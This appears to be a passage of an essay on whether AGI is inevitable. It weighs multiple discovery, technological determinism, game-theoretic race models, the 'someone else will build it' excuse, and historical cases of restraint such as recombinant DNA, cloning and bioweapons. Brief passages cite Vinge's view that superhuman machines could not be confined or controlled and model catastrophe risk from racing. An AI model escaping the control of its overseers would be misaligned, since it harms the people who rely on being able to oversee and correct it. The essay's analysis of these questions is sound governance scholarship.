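Suppose the average is 1. People then miss more than a third of the discoveries available to them, and history books can only include the 63% that somebody made. About 42% of those (26 out of 63) will be multiples. A historian might well conclude from so many multiples that discoveries happen as soon as they can, because there is no record of the missed ones. So even a long list of multiples doesn't show that any particular discovery was bound to happen when it did.

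This offers less support for the hope that AGI will never arrive, because a discovery that everyone misses in one period can still be made later. If the average stays at 1, the chance that everyone misses a discovery is 14% over two periods and 0.7% over five. For a discovery to have a good chance of never happening, the average has to fall and stay low, perhaps because people lose interest or a ban works. If the averages for all future periods added up to only 2, there would be a 14% chance that nobody ever made the discovery.

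The model also assumes that people succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AGI. Its developers use similar chips and methods, and a single treaty could stop many of them at once. With an average of 5 successes, the model gives less than a 1% chance that everyone fails. If there were a 20% chance of a treaty that stopped them all, the true chance of that would be over 20%.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million papers for cases in which several papers independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. It found that breakthroughs tend to be made by several researchers independently, as Merton thought, but that more of them have a large number of discoverers than the Poisson model of chance predicts. This could be because some problems attract far more researchers than others. The measure is indirect, because two papers can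 displace the same earlier work without containing the same discovery.

Most research seems to have few duplicates. Matt Clancy, who reviews studies of innovation, collects attempts to count them in *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun). In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. The figure was 2.9% in structural biology, where duplicated work is unusually easy to see because researchers deposit the protein shapes they work out in a shared database before publication. Disputes over who invented something first arose for only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

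Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54–67%. But important ideas attract more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that an idea is still unpublished falls to 12% after twenty years and about 0.5% after fifty.

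Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust, but its details are not. The discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. By contrast, people have known for decades that AGI would matter, and companies are spending enormous sums on it. AGI may still depend on some idea that looks unimportant today, which could delay it. But with so many people looking for ways forward, it would be surprising if they all missed the idea forever.

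### Against a fixed order

The claim that humanity must develop the same technologies in the same order is much easier to attack. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies to the Mechanize essay at length. (He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so he has a commercial interest too.)

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that different civilisations developed independently. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but people can push carts and wheelbarrows. Mesoamericans also had roads, including a raised, paved Maya road more than sixty miles long. The toys support the claim that separate societies develop the same ideas, but they undermine the claim that societies adopt the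 efficient solution once they have it. Bostrom also distinguishes obtaining a capability from using it.

Drago gives other examples. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the method for making Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state and coordinated in other ways.

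These societies differed in so many ways that a determinist could say the necessary conditions were never the same. This is harder to say of twentieth-century science, where both sides started from the same published knowledge. During the First World War, according to studies that Clancy reviews, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that researchers in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

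People can also change the order deliberately. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and it became cheap partly because of that support. Drago thinks AI is another example. Google published the design of the transformer, on which today's language models are based, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that depended on donations. He claims choices like these brought AGI decades closer. They probably affected the date, but it is hard to know whether they moved it by decades.

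These examples refute a fixed order, unless "roughly" in the Mechanize claim allows for delays of more than a thousand years. But most of them do little to show that people could avoid AGI forever. Mexico has carts today, researchers have worked out how the Romans made their concrete, and Diaconis eventually got help with his problem.

### Against AGI sooner or later

Drago's better objection to the argument that AGI will eventually be built is that Barnett and colleagues change their claim halfway through. They first say that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously when conditions are right. By the time they discuss nuclear power, they defend only the claim that nobody can prevent technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

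The narrower claim is more plausible and matters more for AGI, but it has much less evidence behind it. Aztec street grids and the two telephone filings made on the same day are irrelevant to it, because nobody was trying to stop either technology. The remaining evidence is mainly nuclear weapons and a few failed restrictions on technologies that already existed.

Drago also calls the claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and that any they didn't develop did not. He is right if people judge the advantage only afterwards. But a researcher could test the claim by listing the technologies that experts judged decisive at the time and counting how many were built within, say, fifty years. Barnett and colleagues instead choose their own examples and explain away the ones that don't fit.

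Other critics stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have launched a nuclear war. A war would have changed the order and timing of later inventions, but it would have prevented AGI only if nobody had survived or the survivors had never rebuilt an advanced economy. Otherwise it would have delayed AGI, perhaps by centuries. The example therefore shows that AGI is not certain, but it gives little reason to think AGI could be avoided in a future that anyone would want.

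A more interesting objection is that humanity may get better at deliberately controlling technology. Nearly all the evidence for determinism comes from periods when countries could barely coordinate and nobody foresaw most inventions. If governments became much better at forecasting, negotiating and checking that others kept their promises, past failures of control would be a poor guide to the future. AI might help them do all three. This objection applies both to whether AGI is eventually built and to the order in which inventions appear, because it is a reason to doubt the past as a guide to either. But the same AI systems might help people evade controls, and a world that coordinated well might still decide to build AGI.

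Keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, thinks the Mechanize founders have misused their own metaphor. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller observes that not all water is at the bottom of the sea. Some is in lakes and clouds, and some has been frozen in glaciers for more than a million years. Similarly, Thailand still has a king, and the Amish still live without much modern technology.

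The Amish show that a community can decline to use what others have invented, but not that it can keep everyone else from inventing it. A country that gave up AGI in the way the Amish gave up cars would not stop somebody abroad from building it. A restriction that covered everyone might prevent AGI for a very long time, but the argument then depends on whether such a restriction could last.

Keller admits that we may be unable to stop technological development, but argues that the route it takes still matters. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire because a small country could not afford to run it forever. Canada, Australia and India all became independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died and millions were displaced when India became independent in 1947.

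Keller's determinism is mainly about what technology does to society, and it leads to pessimism rather than to recruiting people to build the technology. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour would have less reason to treat them well. Keller therefore thinks that people who speed up automation should justify doing so rather than pretend they have no choice.

### Will agents beat tools?

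Even if AGI is coming, Drago doubts that it has to replace people. He thinks AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them, at least for a long time. People who want to keep their jobs far outnumber the companies trying to automate those jobs, so makers of AI tools for workers would have more customers and learn faster from them. Solar panels became cheap similarly, as manufacturers gained experience. But he admits that this works only while ordinary people have money to spend. Once enough of them have lost their jobs, the market for tools shrinks. He also says he cannot guarantee his approach will succeed.

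Recent evidence favours Mechanize's view of the direction in which AI is developing. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude took on much more of the company's research during 2026, though still under human supervision. In that role, Claude is somewhere between a tool for researchers and a replacement for them, and the arrangement might last for years.

The dispute has less bearing on whether people build AGI than on what happens afterwards. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would be AGI even if its maker sold it only as an assistant to lawyers and accountants. AGI could therefore be inevitable even if Drago is right that tools will win in the market.

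### How belief affects the outcome

Fisher and Severini think that disagreements about AI's future are more about how history works than about computers. People's predictions depend on whether they think non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead they think anyone can predict, and whether they expect technological progress to speed up, stay steady or stall. In Fisher and Severini's view, science can't prove an answer to any of these questions.

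Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster of technological trends, have long disagreed about the overall course of technological progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he thinks each curve gives way to a steeper one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis replies that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. The first half of an S-curve looks very like an exponential, so the same data can support either view.

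Neither extrapolating past growth nor fitting an S-curve to it has a good record. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

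Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. If that continues, researchers have to double their efforts every 13 years to keep producing ideas at the same rate. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will accelerate by itself, though AI systems that do research could supply much of the extra effort.

They go too far in saying that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to believe that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That may be true of people who expect AGI very soon, but AGI could also arrive through slow, steady progress over two centuries. Only permanent stagnation, or an obstacle specific to AGI, would rule that out. A person's view of history should therefore strongly affect when they expect AGI, but have less effect on whether they expect it at all.

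Fisher and Severini's most important point is that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. A company that thinks stopping work would cut the chance of anyone building a dangerous AGI from 90% to 60% has an excellent reason to stop. If it thinks the chance is 100% whatever it does, stopping would only give away its lead. Vinge had already predicted that people would race for the advantage of being first. Fisher and Severini add that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

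Barnett and colleagues reason in this way when they write that the only real choice is to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. Drago thinks their recruiting is inconsistent with this claim, since nobody needs to work for something that will happen regardless. He compares them to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start it. The criticism isn't quite fair, because someone who thinks full automation is both certain and good can sensibly want it ten years earlier. But Barnett and colleagues can't use inevitability to excuse harm caused by hurrying, because by their own account people can change the date.

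Fisher and Severini offer an argument rather than data, and nobody has measured how much the belief that AGI is inevitable contributes to the race. Companies could race for profit alone, even if they all thought that AGI was avoidable. But if the belief does contribute, the opposite belief could slow the race, because a developer that expected its rivals to stop would lose much less by stopping too.

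## Whether competition would force AGI to be built

Competition might push people towards AGI even if history doesn't fix the path of technology. Barnett and colleagues end up relying on this argument, but it is much older than their essay. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought every advance in automation gives its owner such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that work would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were terrified of it. He argued that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

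Vinge claimed that if the singularity is possible, nobody can prevent it, but he was not certain that it would happen. He admitted that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and machines might never catch up.

One strength of the argument is that advances come in small steps. A bank gains a little by automating its call centre, and a little more by then automating its loan decisions. There may be no step at which a company would obviously profit by stopping.

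If only one country bans AGI, the "someone else" could be any other country, but if all governments enforced a ban, it could only be people willing to break it in secret. Vinge also thought that nobody could confine superhuman machines, and that they would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a problem for his argument, because a machine that nobody controls gives its builder little competitive advantage. Competition can therefore drive people to take the last step only if they expect to keep control, or at least to profit before they lose it.

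The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more careful version in 2015, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt technologies for many reasons, but those whose technologies make them rich and strong tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or be imitated by them. This can happen even if nobody wants it. For example, Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, Japan was building railways and a modern army.

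Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale. People's choices matter a great deal within one company or one decade, but selection among many rival states matters more over centuries. Selection also requires rivalry strong enough that societies suffer for falling behind, and a technology whose advantages outweigh its drawbacks. An isolated island, for example, faces little rivalry and can do without cannons for a long time.

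AGI fits some of these conditions well, since rivalry between the United States and China is intense. But selection better explains how technologies spread than why somebody invents them, because no country can gain an advantage from a machine that doesn't exist yet. Selection would also fail if the first AGI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to imitate its builders. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect countries to adopt a controllable AGI once one exists. Whether they build the first one depends on what they expect it and each other to do.

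### A game with two players

Suppose two countries can each race to build AGI or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back each gets 50. Building AGI carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe worth −200 to both countries. If both race, they have equal odds of winning and *p* stays the same. The payoffs to one of the countries are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
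|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −200*p* |
| Race | 100 − 300*p* | 50 − 250*p* |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when 100 − 300*p* is greater than 50, so *p* must be below 1/6, or about 17%. If the rival races, racing is the better choice at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because the rival will expose both countries to the danger anyway and holding back only gives up the chance of winning.

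If *p* is 10%, a country that races gets 70 when its rival holds back and 25 when its rival also races. A country that holds back gets 50 when its rival does too and −20 when its rival races. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 25, although both would have got 50 by holding back.

If *p* is 30%, racing alone earns 10, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same and get 50. A country that expects its rival to race will still race, because −25 is better than −60. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone.

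The more dangerous AGI seems, the less a country needs to trust its rival to hold back itself. At a risk of 20%, a country should race if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. At a risk of 30%, the cut-off is about 53%, and at 50% it is 80%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier, arguing that a catastrophe shared by both sides cancels out of their calculations and leaves the fear of coming second to drive an arms race. In the game above, the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to race, because if the rival would hold back, the country's own decision to race creates the danger.

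*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that speeds up as a precaution may therefore cause the race it was guarding against.

### Which game are they playing?

Which game the rivals play depends on what each believes the risk to be. If they disagree, one government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would much rather both held back, but once it realises the first will race, its best reply is to race too.

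Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people assume too quickly that AI is an arms race. She contrasts an arms race with a "suicide race". In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons takes all of the other's possessions, worth 10, so building is always the better choice. In her suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build, even if the other player does.

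Her third game is a mixture of these, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. If the other player holds back, building now earns −1 on average and holding back earns 0, but if the other player builds, building (−6) is better than holding back (−10). Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does. With Grace's payoffs, this is true for any chance of doom between 45% and 90%.

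That range starts far above 1/6 because doom in her game is no worse for a player than losing to a rival. The thresholds are very sensitive to such choices, and Grace says that her numbers are made up. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That is below 1/6, so with a catastrophe worth −200 the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But a value of −200 makes extinction only twice as bad as winning is good. If extinction is worth −2,000, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, and under the same researchers' estimates the two countries are in the game where restraint is stable.

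Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and a side that devotes itself fully to safety has no chance of finishing first. The best strategy in the model is still to go as slowly as possible, because half of the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the opponent, and a safer opponent is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends heavily on that assumption about sharing, since a rival who couldn't or wouldn't use the research would gain nothing from it. Still, the example shows how unreliable intuitions about races are, because its conditions seem to obviously favor racing.

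Real rivals also choose repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that observe each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, the only stable outcome is "pacing", in which the leading firm waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, as in the simple game.

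The comparison comes down to growth against danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Starting level with safety, pacing together is worth at least as much to the firms as racing together when

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

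where λ<sup>eff</sup> is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth what it is actually worth. If racing together made profits grow at 20% a year and pacing at 10%, pacing would be the better deal for both once that rate reached 10% a year. That is an alarming amount of danger for firms to need before they slow down. One reason is that these firms count only their lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, Fudenberg and Koh point out, pacing would be easier to sustain.

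In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI firms publicly backed slowing down. This is consistent with firms wanting to slow down only if the others do too, though such statements are easy to make. Even if they mean it, keeping pace with safety research would only delay AGI. Safety research in the model never stops advancing, so firms that keep level with it eventually reach any capability they want.

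### From two players to many

Restraint seems hopeless when many actors could build AGI. If each actor independently refrains with probability 0.9, the chance that nobody builds it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for 5 actors, but only 0.5% for 50. For 50 actors to have a 59% chance, each would have to refrain with probability of about 0.99.

A 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. That count is old, and most of those programmes never had anything like the money or computing power of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Probably closer to ten developers could reach the frontier in 2026, counting a few American and a few Chinese companies, though this is a rough guess. With ten actors, the formula gives 35%. The number of actors will grow if computing gets cheaper, so a calculation based on today's leaders is too optimistic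 about the long run.

The bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes independence, which is as doubtful here as it was for multiple discoveries. If one developer found convincing evidence that AGI would be uncontrollable, the others would probably hear of it. Grace points out that almost everyone avoids eating sand without any treaty, because almost nobody has a reason to eat it. People can also make the same choice because they fear disapproval, or because similar countries pass similar laws.

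Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers come to see AGI as far too dangerous, and that each then refrains from building it with probability 0.999. Otherwise, each refrains with probability 0.5. The average for any one developer is still about 0.9, but the chance that none of 50 builds AGI is now 76% instead of 0.5%. If the 0.999 were even slightly lower, at 0.98, that chance would drop to about 29%.

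Correlation between actors can also make restraint less likely. If one company starts racing, it may convince all the others that they have to race too, and a mistaken belief that AGI is safe could spread as easily as a justified fear. The number of actors matters less than what they are likely to believe and whether any of them would disagree.

### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, examines how much safety several teams will sacrifice to build the first AI. It assumes that the teams are already racing, so it doesn't address whether competition would force AGI to be built.

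Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as disaster.

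Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

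(If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety.) The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Teams choose differently if they know their own capability, or everyone's, and the formulas for those cases are longer. With *μ* = 1, which means that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
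|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here, though an extra team can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related recent finding that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

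In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more surprisingly makes the teams less safe. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that secrecy about capabilities makes pacing harder. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so information can't help anyone respond to a rival that becomes less cautious. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed need to see what the others are doing, because otherwise a rival can build up a large lead before they react.

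The model assumes that someone will build AGI, so its results are not evidence that anyone will. Every team enters the race, and one always finishes. A team can choose complete safety but can't stay out, and the model includes no payoff for a world in which nobody builds AGI.

The model gives a reason to doubt that *p* in the two-player game stays the same when both sides race. Suppose one country building alone runs a 30% risk, but two countries racing each other run a 50% risk. A country that races against a racing rival then gets −75, while one that lets its rival build alone gets −60. So even a country that is sure its rival will race does better by holding back, provided the rival takes more care when it has no competition.

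### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People use competition to justify building AGI, as well as to predict that it will be built. A developer may say that it would be better if nobody built AGI, but that refusing to build it would change nothing because somebody else would.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research is bad for the world but says, truthfully, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't. If this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a crime it wouldn't excuse. Even a hired killer could use it, since somebody else can always be found to do the killing.

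Glover nevertheless thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view, an action that makes no difference isn't wrong. He also rejects the obvious reply, "What if everyone did that?" The scientist can answer that he is proposing that people take such jobs only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, and that the result would be the same if everyone followed that rule.

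Glover's better reply is that actions usually make more difference than they seem to. The scientist could do useful research instead. His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. But Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might still do more good by taking the job.

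Small contributions count as well. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice losing a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, so each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, if a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous AGI forward by a thousand days, each is responsible for about a day, even though nobody could detect one engineer's effect.

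For AGI, the premise of the excuse, that someone else would build it anyway, may be false. Suppose there are five possible builders, and each has an independent 90% chance of refraining. If one drops out, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will build it. With fifty builders, the chance is over 99%, and the excuse is much stronger. Even then, the others might take longer. A developer whose withdrawal would delay AGI by two years can say that withdrawing makes no difference only if those two years don't matter.

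AI companies usually make a stronger claim than the weapons scientist, which is that they will do it better. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it would happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, describes itself as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

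This could be a good justification, but a company that uses it has to account for the effect of joining the race. In the race model with maximum enmity, *μ* = 1, and no information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. All teams in that model have the same motives, so it can't show whether an unusually careful third team would help. Such a team would at least have to make up for the extra pressure it put on the other two, and its precautions would make it less likely to win.

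A company that builds AGI only because others would build it anyway loses that reason once the others credibly stop. OpenAI accepted a limited version of this principle in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a careful project whose values it shared came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

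## Technologies that were possible and were held back

People leave many things unbuilt, even when competition gives them reasons to build. If these include very valuable technologies that people thought too dangerous or too wrong to pursue, AGI might also go unbuilt. But "held back" can mean that people stopped the research, allowed research but prevented a working version, or built the technology and then declined to use it. A technology that people built but never used is not a precedent for AGI never being built.

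Grace lists technologies she thinks are valuable but that people pursue far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people assume.

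Her examples are much better evidence for delay than for prevention. Penicillin arrived eleven years late, the vaccine trials eventually became legal again, and there are hundreds of nuclear power stations.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looks for a narrower kind of case. As AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines it, somebody must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would fall on other people. This rules out a company that drops a product because it might bankrupt the company. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied three cases in detail:

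- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about building them cheaply.
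- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without them cost between 100,000 and a million lives during the covid pandemic. Ethics boards take the blame if a trial they approve goes wrong, but almost nobody blames them for the deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented.

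These forgone sums are enormous, but it isn't clear that any one country or company could have collected them. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, can capture some of the benefit by charging for what they make.

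The geoengineering case also shows how quickly a taboo can collapse. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the convention against discussing the subject, and within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

### Why restraint is easy to miss

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected many more cases. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has said his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

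He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little trace. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but few know about Teller's larger bomb. Some abandoned projects left no public record. When historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that the technology would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

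Missing records could make us greatly underestimate how often governments gave up technologies. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 technologies, built 60 and deliberately gave up 40, but only 10 of the 40 left records. A historian would find 70 technologies and conclude that governments gave up one in seven, when the true figure was two in five.

Deliberate restraint can also be overcounted, because an official whose project has failed has good reason to say he cancelled it on principle. Maas grants that the reasons are often hard to untangle, and that some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. One of his examples is the electric car, which he suggests lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Buyers may instead have wanted to drive further than the batteries of the time allowed.

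We also can't learn from a list of successful restraint how often restraint succeeds, because the list leaves out the failures. Maas concludes from his list only that we should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint than we otherwise would be. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* he adds that he doesn't yet think restraint is the right strategy for AGI. To learn more, we have to look at what people stopped in particular cases, and how.

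### Three cases from biology and medicine

*Recombinant DNA.* In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and the bacteria were of a kind that lives in the human gut. Her plan alarmed colleagues and led to a first conference on the risks in 1973 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking everyone to stop experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that combined bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses (*Trust in Science*).

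The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions. The main principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into rules for the scientists it funded. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines in both Europe and America. The rules became much looser within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. By 1982 American patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

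During the pause, diabetics still had insulin from pigs and cattle, but researchers who wanted to study individual genes had no comparable substitute. They stopped anyway, without a law or treaty requiring it. However, they were a small community and correctly expected to start again soon.

*Human reproductive cloning.* In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. It had taken 277 attempts to produce one lamb. Many countries, including Britain in 2001, then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, but in nearly thirty years nobody has produced a credible case of a cloned child.

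Research has continued in related areas. A team in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. People have thus improved many of the techniques needed to produce a cloned baby without producing one. Anyone who tried would risk miscarriages, a sick child and the end of their career, and most people who want a baby can use IVF or donated eggs or sperm. The temptation has therefore been weak throughout this long period of restraint.

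*Heritable gene editing.* The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it feasible to change an embryo's DNA so that the resulting person could pass the change on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to do this before the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* points out that the discussions closely followed the pattern of the 1970s, moving from informal talks to a published appeal to a large conference.

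In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The editing met no pressing medical need, because clinics already had a reliable way to stop fathers with HIV from infecting their children. For most couples with an inherited disease, screening embryos is a good substitute for editing them.

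Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none explicitly permitted them. Several countries still allow laboratories to edit embryos for research. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, while several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. The restraint has mostly held, but one man with a modest laboratory broke it. If the harm had come from a single edited child being born, rather than from the practice becoming common, punishing him afterwards would not have prevented it.

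### Two kinds of weapon and a warning

*Biological weapons.* President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. It came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Convention allows defensive research and has no system of inspections.

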